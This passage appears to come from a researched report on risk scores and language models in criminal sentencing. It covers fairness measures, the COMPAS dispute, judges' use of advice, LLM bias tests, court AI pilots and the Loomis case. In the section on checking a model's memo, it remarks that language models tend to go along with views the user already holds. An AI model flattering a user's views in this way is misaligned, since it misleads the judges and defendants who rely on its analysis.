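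Risk scores have a similar problem because developers usually train them on arrests or convictions. Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 people, 400 of whom commit a new crime. If the police catch 75 percent of the reoffenders in group A but only 50 percent in group B, the records will show reoffending rates of 30 and 20 percent. A tool that predicts these records perfectly will rate group A as riskier, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026), tools that rely on past arrests, charges and supervision violations tend to reproduce racial and socioeconomic disparities.

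### Why leaving out race is not enough

Removing race from the inputs may not remove its effect, because other inputs can stand in for it. In the burglary example, suppose that the groups are the same size, that 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B are unemployed, and that judges ignored employment. A model given data on employment but not group will learn that unemployed burglars got 28.8 months on average and employed ones 25.2. Its average estimate is then about 28.1 months for group A and 25.9 for group B, so more than a third of the six-month gap remains. The model also adds a penalty for unemployment that the judges did not impose. It estimates 28.8 months for an unemployed man from group B, when the judges would have given him 24.

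Virginia's original risk checklist did not include race either. Stevenson and Doleac found that, among defendants facing prison, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. The four inputs that contributed most to the racial gap in scores were earlier imprisonment, employment, gender and marriage. Employment and marriage are the easiest to object to, since being single or out of work is not blameworthy. But when Virginia later dropped both, the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities in sentencing changed.

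Age can also act as a stand-in for race, because Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white ones, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out. They also note that leaving out a characteristic can hurt the group the omission was meant to protect. A tool that ignores gender can overestimate women's risk of reoffending, because it treats them like men with similar records.

Developers can try to remove the links between group and other inputs before training, add a fairness requirement during training, or correct the results afterwards. For a jail-time estimate, the developer can include group when fitting the model and then ignore it when making estimates. In the burglary example, the fitted model would attribute the six months to group and none to employment, and it could then estimate 27 months for everyone. This doesn't help if an input results from unequal treatment, such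 as a conviction the defendant has only because police patrolled his street more heavily. All these methods require the developer to know each past defendant's group, so a court that refuses to collect that information can't measure or correct the gap.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about a tool's errors concerns COMPAS, which combines criminal records with a 137-item questionnaire, according to *Judicial Systems in the Age of Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (2026). Scores from 1 to 4 count as low risk and higher scores as medium or high. Courts have used COMPAS at sentencing, including in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis* (covered in a later section). But the dispute began with scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide on pretrial release.

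In *Machine Bias* (2016), the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared those scores with whether the defendants reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among people who did reoffend, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

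The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), replied that a score meant the same thing whatever a person's race. In ProPublica's own data, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. Both sides had described the data correctly, but they disagreed about which comparison shows whether a tool is fair. The two comparisons were bound to give different answers because the recorded reoffending rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

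### Why the fairness measures conflict

Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people. The reoffending rate is 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. In each group, the tool flags 60 percent of the reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend.

In group A, the tool flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 300 are 60 percent of everyone flagged, so it flags 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. The other 500 people in the group don't reoffend, so the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, is 200 out of 500, or 40 percent. In group B, the tool flags 120 of the 200 reoffenders and 200 people in total, so it flags 80 wrongly. The group has 800 non-reoffenders, so its false positive rate is 10 percent.

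| Measure | Group A | Group B | What equality on this measure protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% | A flag means the same thing for everyone |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 60% | 60% | The tool misses reoffenders equally often in each group |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 10% | People who would stay out of trouble run the same risk of a wrong label |
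| Share of the whole group flagged | 50% | 20% | No group carries more of the burden |

No adjustment can make the first three rows equal while the reoffending rates differ, unless the tool makes no false alarms or flags no reoffenders at all. If *p* is the reoffending rate, *t* the share of reoffenders flagged and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, then

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *t*

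The second and third terms are the same for both groups. The first is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so group A's false positive rate is four times group B's.

A developer could lower group A's false positive rate to 10 percent by requiring a higher score to flag people in that group. Suppose the tool then flags only 25 percent of group A's reoffenders. It would wrongly flag 150 fewer people but miss 175 more reoffenders. Two people with the same score could get different labels because they belong to different groups, and flagged people would have a 71 percent chance of reoffending in group A and a 60 percent chance in group B. Someone mainly concerned about the people in group A who would not reoffend might accept these effects, but a future victim of one of the 175 additional missed reoffenders might not, and victims often come from the same neighbourhoods as offenders.

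I think the court should settle this before it buys a tool, because a vendor can nearly always find one measure on which the product looks fair. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review by Desmarais and colleagues (2021) of 11 studies of pretrial tools. It found that accuracy was generally comparable across racial groups, although three studies reported lower accuracy for defendants of colour. The review used the measure in the table's first row, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that measures based on false positives might have led to a different assessment. The first three measures in the table also treat recorded reoffending as actual reoffending, so unequal policing distorts them. The fourth only counts who was flagged, so an evaluator can calculate it without those records.

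An evaluator can check whether jail-time estimates tend to be too high or too low for each group, even though such estimates have no false positives. If estimates for group A run two months above the sentences imposed and those for group B run two months below, lawyers for group A will advise their clients to accept worse plea offers. The evaluator should also check how often the error range contains the actual sentence in each group. Passing both checks shows only that the estimates match past sentences equally well for the two groups.

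### How people respond to the same score

Identical risk scores can affect defendants unequally, depending on how people use them. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports experiments in which laypeople predicted pretrial risk with or without an algorithm's score. Participants who used the score made higher risk predictions about Black defendants and lower ones about white defendants. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, the advice reduced false positives for both groups but had an unequal racial effect among high-risk defendants. Checking the algorithm alone could not have revealed this, because part of the difference came from how people used the score. However, the participants were not judges and never met a defendant.

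Studies of judges in Virginia, where the tool recommends alternatives to custody for low-risk offenders, also found racial differences in how judges used it, but they differ on which defendants were affected. In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac found the difference among people who were not recommended for an alternative. Judges were about three percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants in this group from custody than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. The difference among people who were recommended for an alternative was not statistically significant. The study announced by Tulane University did find a difference in that second group. Judges declined to follow the recommendation more often for Black defendants, who received 6 percent fewer alternatives and jail terms about a month longer than similar white defendants. The abstract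 of another version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Virginia Courts’ Algorithmic Recidivism Risk Assessment Failed to Lower Incarceration Rates*, also reports that judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for white defendants.

These differences don't show that the tool made sentencing less equal, because judges may have treated the groups just as differently before. Stevenson and Doleac found no significant statewide change in the racial gap after the tool was introduced. In the appendix, they estimate that the gap in sentence length grew by 0.6 months, with a 95 percent range from a narrowing of about 0.2 months to a widening of about 1.4 months. Among the judges who responded most to the tool, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 percent relative to white defendants'. The researchers call this a red flag but hesitate to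 generalise from it, because judges who respond strongly to a score may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

If judges had always followed the recommendations, the effect on racial disparity would have depended on how much a low-risk score reduced the sentence. In the researchers' simulations, if every low-risk defendant had avoided custody, Black defendants' sentences would have risen by about 18 percent relative to white defendants', because fewer Black defendants qualified. If low-risk defendants facing prison had received 12 months in jail instead, the relative increase would have been about 5 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

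Findings from elsewhere are mixed. Skeem and colleagues (2019) gave practising judges written cases and found that risk scores widened the sentencing gap between rich and poor defendants. In the Dane County bail trial, the null result held for all racial groups. Albright (2019) found that racial gaps in Kentucky's bail decisions grew after a risk tool was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this largely to regional differences in how much judges used the tool, while Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, emphasise that judges overrode it more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The explanation matters because training judges to treat similar defendants alike won't remove a gap caused by differences in use between counties.

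### Fair advice, unfair decisions

Ge and colleagues point out that a designer can't know in advance which recommendations a judge will follow. They look for advice that cannot widen the gap between groups, no matter which parts of it the judge follows, and call it *compliance-robustly fair*. Their main measure of the gap resembles the false positive comparison above. Among people who would not reoffend, it compares the share of each group that receives leniency.

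For example, suppose a judge working alone chooses an alternative to custody for 60 percent of the white defendants who would not reoffend and 40 percent of the Black defendants who would not, a gap of 20 percentage points. Two tools are each fair when considered alone, because one recommends an alternative for 70 percent of each group and the other recommends it for 50 percent of each.

| Whose recommendations the judge follows | Gap with the 70% tool (points) | Gap with the 50% tool (points) |
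|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 20 | 20 |
| White defendants' only | 30 | 10 |
| Black defendants' only | 10 | 10 |
| Everybody's | 0 | 0 |

If a judge follows the 70 percent tool's advice only for white defendants, she gives leniency to 70 percent of them but still to only 40 percent of Black defendants. The advice gives her a reason to be more lenient with the group she already favoured. The 50 percent tool can't have this effect, because 50 percent lies between her rates for the two groups.

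Ge and colleagues prove that advice is compliance-robust exactly when its own gap is no larger than the judge's and, in every type of case, it is at least as lenient as she is to the disadvantaged group and no more lenient than she is to the favoured group. The guarantee also covers a judge who follows the advice only some of the time or moves only part of the way towards it, so it holds whatever her weight of advice.

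The 50 percent tool narrows the gap partly by recommending custody for white defendants whom the judge would have spared, though the conditions don't require this. A tool that recommended leniency for 60 percent of each group would also meet them, without making anyone worse off. But the conditions prevent the advice from being more lenient to white defendants than the judge is, so it can't help those she treats too harshly. If she already treats the groups equally, the only advice that meets the conditions is a copy of her own decisions.

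The method also has practical drawbacks. It uses race as an input, so two people with the same record may get different recommendations, and a court would need to know whether its law permits that. It also needs a good estimate of what each judge would do without the tool. If those estimates are off by up to 2 percentage points, the gap could still widen by as much as 8 percentage points. Sometimes no advice can be compliance-robust, fair in isolation and more accurate than the judge all at once. Ge and colleagues suggest that giving up fairness in isolation may then be better, since the defendant experiences the judge's decision rather than the recommendation.

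### The test on Virginia's judges

The researchers tested their method by simulation on 22,433 Virginia sentencing decisions from 2000 to 2004. They used cases from before the risk tool's launch to estimate how each judge sentenced without it, counting sentences below the guidelines as lenient. They used cases from 2003 and 2004 to estimate when each judge followed the tool, then calculated what 170 judges would have decided with different advice.

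The actual Virginia tool made nearly every judge's decisions less accurate and less fair. Advice designed only for accuracy improved accuracy but widened the racial gap for 54 percent of judges. Advice that was fair in isolation helped on average, though 27 percent of judges became less accurate and 14 percent less fair. The compliance-robust advice improved both accuracy and fairness for almost every judge, and the gap widened for only two judges, by a negligible amount. With the other kinds of advice, the judges whose fairness worsened most tended to follow advice more lenient than their own judgment more often when the defendant was white.

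No judge saw the new advice, and the simulation assumes that judges would have followed it in the same pattern as they followed the old tool. The fairness guarantee doesn't depend on that assumption, but the size of the gains does. The finding about the actual tool is also in some tension with Stevenson and Doleac, who found no significant statewide change in the racial gap. They compared real sentences before and after the launch, while Ge and colleagues compared modelled decisions, using a different definition of fairness. I give more weight to the real sentences as evidence of what the old tool did. The simulation is better evidence that advice which is fair in isolation can lead to unfair decisions when particular judges use it.

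### An audit in five steps

A court can find out where a gap enters by comparing the judge's initial judgement, the advice and the final decision for each group.

1. Record all three for every eligible case, including those where staff skipped the form, and record the defendant's group separately from the tool's inputs. Virginia's sentencing data did not include race, so Stevenson and Doleac had to match them with court records, and two counties dropped out.
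2. Compare cases with the same offence and a similar record, but report the unadjusted gap too. Adjusting for employment or earlier arrests can hide inequality that works through them.
3. Calculate the gap between groups in the initial judgements, in the advice and in the final decisions. A gap in the initial judgements comes from the judges or from differences between the cases, and a gap in the advice comes from the tool or its data. If the gap is wider in the final decisions than in the initial ones, the advice has made things worse.
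4. Calculate the weight of advice for each group, separately for advice that is harsher than the initial judgement and advice that is more lenient.
5. For a risk score, calculate all the error rates in the table above for each group, and state how many outcomes are missing because the person was in custody.

The fourth step can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in averages. In this invented audit of a burglary court, the estimate was six months above the initial judgement in half of each group's cases and six months below it in the other half.

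| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average initial judgement (months) | 28 | 28 |
| Average estimate (months) | 28 | 28 |
| Weight of advice when the estimate was higher | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Weight of advice when the estimate was lower | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average weight of advice | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Average final sentence (months) | 28.9 | 27.1 |

The judges' initial sentences showed no gap between groups A and B, and neither did the tool's advice. On average, the judges gave the advice the same weight for both groups. But they accepted harsh advice more readily for group A and lenient advice more readily for group B, and a gap of 1.8 months appeared in their final sentences.

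An audit that looked only at final sentences would probably miss a small gap in how the advice affects two groups of defendants. If burglary sentences typically vary by 12 months around their average, 200 cases per group give a margin of error of about 2.4 months either way. The change from initial to final sentence varies much less, by about 2 months in this example, so the same 400 cases would measure the gap to within about 0.4 months.

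The right response depends on where the gap appears. If it is in the advice, the developer has to change the inputs, the training data or the cutoff. If it appears between the advice and the final decision, a better model won't necessarily help, and the court has to work on how judges use the advice. Yi-Jen Ho, who led the Tulane University study, suggests prompting judges to pause and reconsider when they depart from a recommendation. In the invented court, judges also treated group A more harshly by following advice, which that prompt wouldn't address. A prompt that showed each judge her own figures from the fourth step would address both kinds of decision.

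## Using language models to help judges decide

A risk score or jail-time estimate gives the judge a number to compare with her own, so a court can measure how far she moves towards it. A language model can influence her without recommending a number. It can read the case file, pick out facts, explain how the law applies and draft the ruling, and each of these can affect the sentence. In 2026 some American judges use language models for research and summaries, but very few say they use them to inform decisions. I know of no published experiment in which judges or law students set sentences with a language model's help.

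### How a memo can change a sentence

Suppose the judge in the burglary case asks a language model for a one-page memo on the case papers, which mention the returned jewellery. One version of the memo opens with the break-in and the earlier theft and puts the jewellery in the last line. Another opens with the jewellery and the apology. Both are accurate and neither suggests a sentence, but the judge might settle on 30 months after reading the first and 22 after reading the second. A third version leaves the jewellery out, and she would notice the omission only if she read the papers herself or heard about the jewellery in court.

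An evaluator can't calculate the weight of advice because the memo contains no recommended number. She has to compare judges who received different memos, or judges who received a memo with judges who didn't.

A draft ruling can have a stronger effect, because it gives reasons for an outcome and a judge who disagrees has to rewrite it. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, raised this objection in the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026), saying that even a human clerk's proposed ruling greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position. Clerks differ in what they overlook, but if a court gives every judge the same software, the same omission may appear in hundreds of cases.

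### What judges use language models for

The best figures on AI use by US federal judges come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by Northwestern University. In December 2025, the researchers surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges, and 112 (22.3 percent) replied. More than 60 percent of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily.

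A separate question asked what they used AI for, and 110 judges answered it.

| Use | Share of judges (%) | Number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0 | 33 |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5 | 17 |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3 | 8 |
| Informing decisions | 4.5 | 5 |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders | 1.8 | 2 |
| Making decisions | 1.8 | 2 |

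The list of uses did not include sentencing, so the responses don't show whether any of the five judges who used AI to inform decisions did so when choosing a prison term. Many respondents, including 31 bankruptcy judges, don't sentence anyone. Among the 43 district judges, who impose sentences for federal felonies, 46.5 percent had never used any of the listed tools at work.

These percentages are rough. Even if the judges who replied were typical, five out of 110 could reflect a true share of about 1.5 to 10 percent. Judges who use AI in ways they would rather not discuss may also have ignored the survey. Fifteen judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work" after reporting earlier that they used one of the tools, and several didn't know what their law clerks were doing with AI.

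*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes Brazilian courts that build their own generative systems, under rules that forbid predicting reoffending from personality traits. Chinese courts use software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts in Pakistan to different combinations of training and access to AI. Judges were more likely to adopt the researchers' assistant if they also received training designed for it. A court would still need to know how using the assistant affects sentences, which this finding doesn't show.

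### The California trial

The Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing Learned Hand, the assistant for judges described at the start, in February 2026. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) puts the contract at roughly $314,000. Six civil judges and their research attorneys use the software mainly for research, summarising motions and helping to draft tentative rulings. Riverside County is running a smaller test under a $10,000 agreement, in which civil and probate attorneys use it mainly to draft research memos.

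The software combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Learned Hand says in its announcement that the software runs several verification passes and links its output to the case file. It can also imitate samples of a judge's writing. That may save her some editing, but I suspect a draft in her own style is also easier to approve without rethinking it.

Accounts of the trial differ on whether it used live cases. In March, court officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges had to review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling, which implies that the cases were live. In May, a court spokesperson told CalMatters that testing used only motions that judges had already decided, although the contract allows live cases. Using decided motions is safer and lets the court compare each draft with the real ruling, but it can't show how a draft affects a judge who hasn't made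 up her mind.

Neither the court nor the company has described a comparison group, so this is not a trial like the Dane County bail study. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias but has not published the results. Court officials would not describe in detail how they will decide whether the tool is safe for criminal cases. The court says it judges the software by the standards it applies to law clerks, such as accurate research and neutral writing, but a memo could meet both standards and still change a judge's sentence through what it emphasises.

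The contract covers motions to exclude evidence from a criminal trial and motions for relief after conviction. Neither involves choosing the original sentence, though a motion for relief can lead a court to reopen it. According to CalMatters, the contract would also permit use on claims under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. The court says this use has not begun. One Los Angeles judge feared that colleagues would "get stuck to that initial analysis", which would be anchoring to a text instead of a number.

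### Research, summaries and drafts

Success at one of these tasks doesn't carry over to the others. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments with law students. In one, with 206 students, software that highlighted passages in legal complaints cut the time they needed by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In the other, 59 students worked much faster on drafting assignments with GPT-4, but the quality of their work changed little or not at all.

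Highlighting leaves the original text in front of the reader, whereas a summary replaces it. A reader who checks the summary against the file may lose the time it saved, while one who doesn't depends on the model's selection of facts.

A better-known weakness of using language models for legal research is that they can cite cases that don't exist. A federal judge told Jaitley and colleagues that a law clerk had written a memo and then asked an AI tool for one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI's memo did not exist. Legal research products that search real databases can reduce this risk, but they may still misstate the ruling in a real case.

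Such errors have reached official rulings. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew decisions that contained made-up quotes and misstated outcomes, the ABA Journal reports, and an appeal court in Georgia overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on invented case law. The New Jersey judge, Julien Neals, then banned his staff from using AI for research and drafting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana, who helped write guidelines for judges, uses AI to search case records and sees no problem with having it proofread opinions. But he told the ABA Journal that judges should not use it to make decisions.

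That distinction is hard to maintain at sentencing. If a judge asks for a summary of the aggravating and mitigating facts, the model has to select the relevant facts and classify them, which is already part of the judgement.

### Tests for bias towards victims and prestige

A model that selects facts might also respond to irrelevant ones. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1, ChatGPT 5 Instant and ChatGPT 5 Thinking. Each model received pairs of short cases that differed in one detail. Liu averaged ten valid answers for each version of a case where possible, and compared the differences between versions with those found in earlier studies of people.

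The first tests concerned the *virtuous victim effect*, the tendency to think better of someone's character because they have been wronged. In the scenario, a student lends a classmate her iPad, and the classmate either returns it or breaks it. In the earlier research, people rated the student's character 0.5 points higher on a nine-point scale when she was a victim. The five models' ratings rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points, and four of the models showed a larger effect than people did.

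In a second case, a man assaulted a woman at a party. People in the earlier research thought less of the victim if she had first consented to some intimacy and then wanted to stop. Liu reports no such penalty in the models, but her data can't establish that. Only the two ChatGPT models rated both versions of the victim, and they gave her 9.0 out of 9 in each, the top of the scale, so no difference could appear.

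The other tests were for a *halo effect*, in which prestige affects an unrelated judgement. The models' compensation awards for discrimination were 1.6 to 3 times as high against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one, compared with 3 times in the human research. When an expert witness in a death penalty case came from Yale rather than Ohio State, the models' ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence changed by at most 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with a human benchmark of 1.5.

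Only one test produced prison terms. In that test, the defendant was either a receptionist or a doctor who had stolen from patients. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers.

| Model | Receptionist (months) | Doctor (months) | Difference (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 37 | 39 | +2 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 41 | 40 | −1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 25 | 38 | +13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 44 | −3 |
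| People in earlier research | – | – | +8 |

The average difference across the four models is smaller than the human one, but a court would buy a particular model, and DeepSeek's difference was larger. The choice of model affected the sentence more than the defendant's job did. DeepSeek gave the receptionist 25 months, while Gemini gave her 47. A longer sentence for the doctor also may not be a bias, since a court may reasonably treat a doctor's theft from patients as a greater breach of trust.

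I would not use these results to call language models fairer or less fair than judges, because the human figures come from different cases and participants, and ten answers per version is a small sample. A court can still use the method to test the exact product it plans to buy. It can take its own past files, change one irrelevant detail and run both versions through the product many times.

### What happens when models sentence alone

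*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those from 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. The paper presents this closeness as a sign that well-prompted models could sentence more accurately.

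The consistency is real, but the accuracy claim depends on treating the judges' average sentence as the right answer. Suppose three judges give a burglar 12, 24 and 36 months. Their average is 24 months, and their sentences differ from it by an average of 8 months. A program that gave every burglar 30 months, regardless of the details of the case, would differ from that average by only 6 months and so would count as more accurate than the judges.

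Models may also respond to different things from judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. Many people would prefer the model's behaviour in an appeal on a point of law. But at sentencing, the facts that make a defendant sympathetic, such as remorse or a hard childhood, are often mitigating and should be considered by the judge.

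In both studies, as in the bail study with Llama 3, the model decided alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find substantial gaps in research on how judges respond to AI advice of any kind, and there seems to be no research on how they respond to advice from language models at sentencing.

Researchers could run the missing experiment by giving judges the same written burglary file and randomly assigning them one of the two accurate memos described above, or no memo. If sentences for this file typically vary by 12 months around their average, they would need about 140 judges per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a four-month difference between two groups. They would need fewer if each judge sentenced several files.

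### A success with debt cases

The strongest evidence that a language model can improve legal decisions comes from civil debt cases. When someone sued by a creditor doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but it should first check that the paperwork meets the law's requirements. Staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each case. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments and found that the court should have refused 4 percent of them because of serious defects.

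They built an assistant that checks seven requirements, for example whether the creditor sued within four years of the last payment. For each requirement, the software finds the relevant pages, and a language model (GPT-4.1) copies out the passages and tables that bear on it. Ordinary software then looks for each passage in the original documents and discards any that it can't find. The model uses only the remaining passages to write a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that links to those passages.

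Sixty-six law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the AI assistant. For each case, three trained research assistants had independently given their answers, and the majority answer was treated as correct.

Students who had the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the seven requirements and took 25.9 percent less time. Average accuracy was about 88 percent without the assistant and 94 percent with it, so the share of wrong answers fell by nearly half. The gains were largest where students had to search through many pages. Accuracy on the date of the last payment and the time limit rose from 78 to 88 percent.

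Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. These losses were smaller than the gains from following correct recommendations. The assistant alone was right about 93 percent of the time. Students working with it did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also replaced the defendants' names with names associated with different races and genders, and the assistant's average accuracy never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points between groups.

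The students were new to the work and had more time than court staff do, so the gains in a real court could be larger or smaller. No group received the recommendations without the cited passages, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the citations. The researchers are planning a year-long study in the Los Angeles court.

### Why choosing a prison term is different

A student who doubts the assistant's answer about the last payment can open the cited page, read the date and count the years. The answer is either right or wrong, and checking it takes less time than finding it. For every requirement, pairs of reviewers agreed on at least 88 percent of their answers before the majority vote.

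In the burglary case, the judge can use the same method to check that the man has an earlier conviction and that he returned the jewellery. But nothing in the file shows how many months returning the jewellery should take off the sentence. If three judges chose 20, 24 and 40 months, there would be no majority, and even if two agreed, the third would not necessarily be wrong. The seven debt requirements are also separate questions, and a case has to meet all of them, whereas a sentencing judge weighs facts against each other. An accurate list of facts therefore still leaves the judge with most of the decision to make.

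Some of the work that goes into a sentence does resemble the debt cases. Someone has to check that the presentence report lists the right convictions and that the guideline calculation uses the right offence level, and count the days the defendant has already spent in custody. A court that wants to use a language model in sentencing could start with these tasks, because a clerk can check each answer against a document or a rule.

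### Statistical evidence for the defence

The defence can also use a model that explains results but doesn't decide anything. Under the Racial Justice Act, a defendant can argue that the court punished him more severely than similar defendants in the same county. Proving this takes data and statistical skill that many defence lawyers lack. A state committee found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled on the merits of a statistical claim after a hearing, and the defendants lost two of them.

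In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?*, Komarla (2026) describes Redo.io, a free platform built on 95,000 California prison records. A lawyer chooses a county, an offence and the earlier convictions to consider. Ordinary code compares how often each racial group received a given outcome, and GPT-5-mini then turns the results into a report for the court. Komarla kept the calculations away from the model because general-purpose models often get statistical problems wrong.

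Human evaluators trained in statistics gave 30 of these reports an average score of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5-mini gave them 0.71. Both gave the reports a perfect score for attributing disparities to the system rather than to any group's supposed criminality. The reports scored lowest on explaining what small or unbalanced samples mean, with about 0.6 from the humans and about 0.5 from the model.

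In one comparison of Mexican and white prisoners, the odds ratio for a property crime outcome was 1.89, with a 95 percent range from 0.78 to 4.55. A lawyer who quoted only the 1.89 in court would seem to have strong evidence of a disparity, but the range includes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no disparity.

The reports also reconciled different measures well in some cases and poorly in others. Suppose that 60 percent of Black defendants and 40 percent of white defendants received a longer sentence for using a gun. Black defendants would be 1.5 times as likely to receive it, but the odds ratio would be 2.25. Both figures are correct, but a report that described the odds ratio as "more than twice as likely" would be wrong, and the prosecutor could easily challenge it.

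Komarla founded the platform. The evaluation covers the quality of the reports, not whether lawyers used them well or courts accepted them. The data include only people who went to prison, so if a county's judges gave white defendants probation more often, the platform's analysis would not capture that part of the disparity. Its reports are best treated as a first draft that helps a lawyer decide whether to hire a statistician.

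### A procedure for checking a model's help

The studies above suggest a procedure for a judge who uses a language model on a sentencing file:

1. Read the file and record a provisional sentence, with the two or three facts that matter most, before opening the model's memo.
2. Trace each fact in the memo to a page in the file. Then check in the other direction, by looking for the important facts from step 1 in the memo.
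3. Look up each case and statute in a legal database, and read the part that the memo relies on.
4. In a new session, give the model the same file and ask for the strongest case for a shorter sentence, then for a longer one.
5. Record the final sentence and the reason for any change from step 1.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. The experiments described earlier had mixed results on deciding before seeing the advice. But because the memo contains no number to compare with the sentence, the record from step 1 is the only way to check afterwards whether the memo changed the sentence.

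The debt trial gives some support for tracing facts to the file, though it tested this only as part of a complete tool. The tool's citations helped students check what the assistant had included. Citations would not show that a memo had left out the returned jewellery, which is why step 2 checks the memo against the file and the file against the memo.

Looking up cited authorities is standard professional advice. Magistrate Judge Allison Goddard told the ABA Journal that she and her clerks use AI to look for invented cases before they issue orders. A search in a legal database will expose an invented case. But none of these studies measured how reliably busy judges run this search, or how often they notice that a real case doesn't support the point it is cited for.

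None of the studies in this section tested asking a language model for the opposite case. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason, in which people relied on an AI assistant more appropriately when it gave reasons against its own advice at times when their trust in it was high. Starting a new session makes sense because language models tend to go along with views the user has already expressed. The model will probably argue either side fluently, whatever the merits, so the exercise can help the judge notice a fact she overlooked but can't establish which side is right.

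All this takes time, and courts buy these tools to save time. In the debt cases, students still saved time because they could check a passage faster than they could have found it. But a sentencing judge has to read the file herself to find out what the memo omits. If she does that properly, the model will save her little time on the decision, though it may save some on drafting the reasons.

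## Giving the defendant notice, reasons and a way to challenge the advice

A judge can check a memo against the case file, and a court can audit its own software, but the defendant usually has neither the software nor its data. To contest the advice, he needs to know that the judge received it, what went into it and how it affected his sentence. Courts and legislatures have so far given defendants only some of this information.

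### Loomis and the secret formula

Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote the best-known ruling on risk scores at sentencing, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His presentence report contained a COMPAS assessment that rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. It included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in the sentence. The judge also cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

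Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information but couldn't verify the score, because its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described how other people with similar histories had behaved, when he had a right to an individual sentence, and that it took his sex into account.

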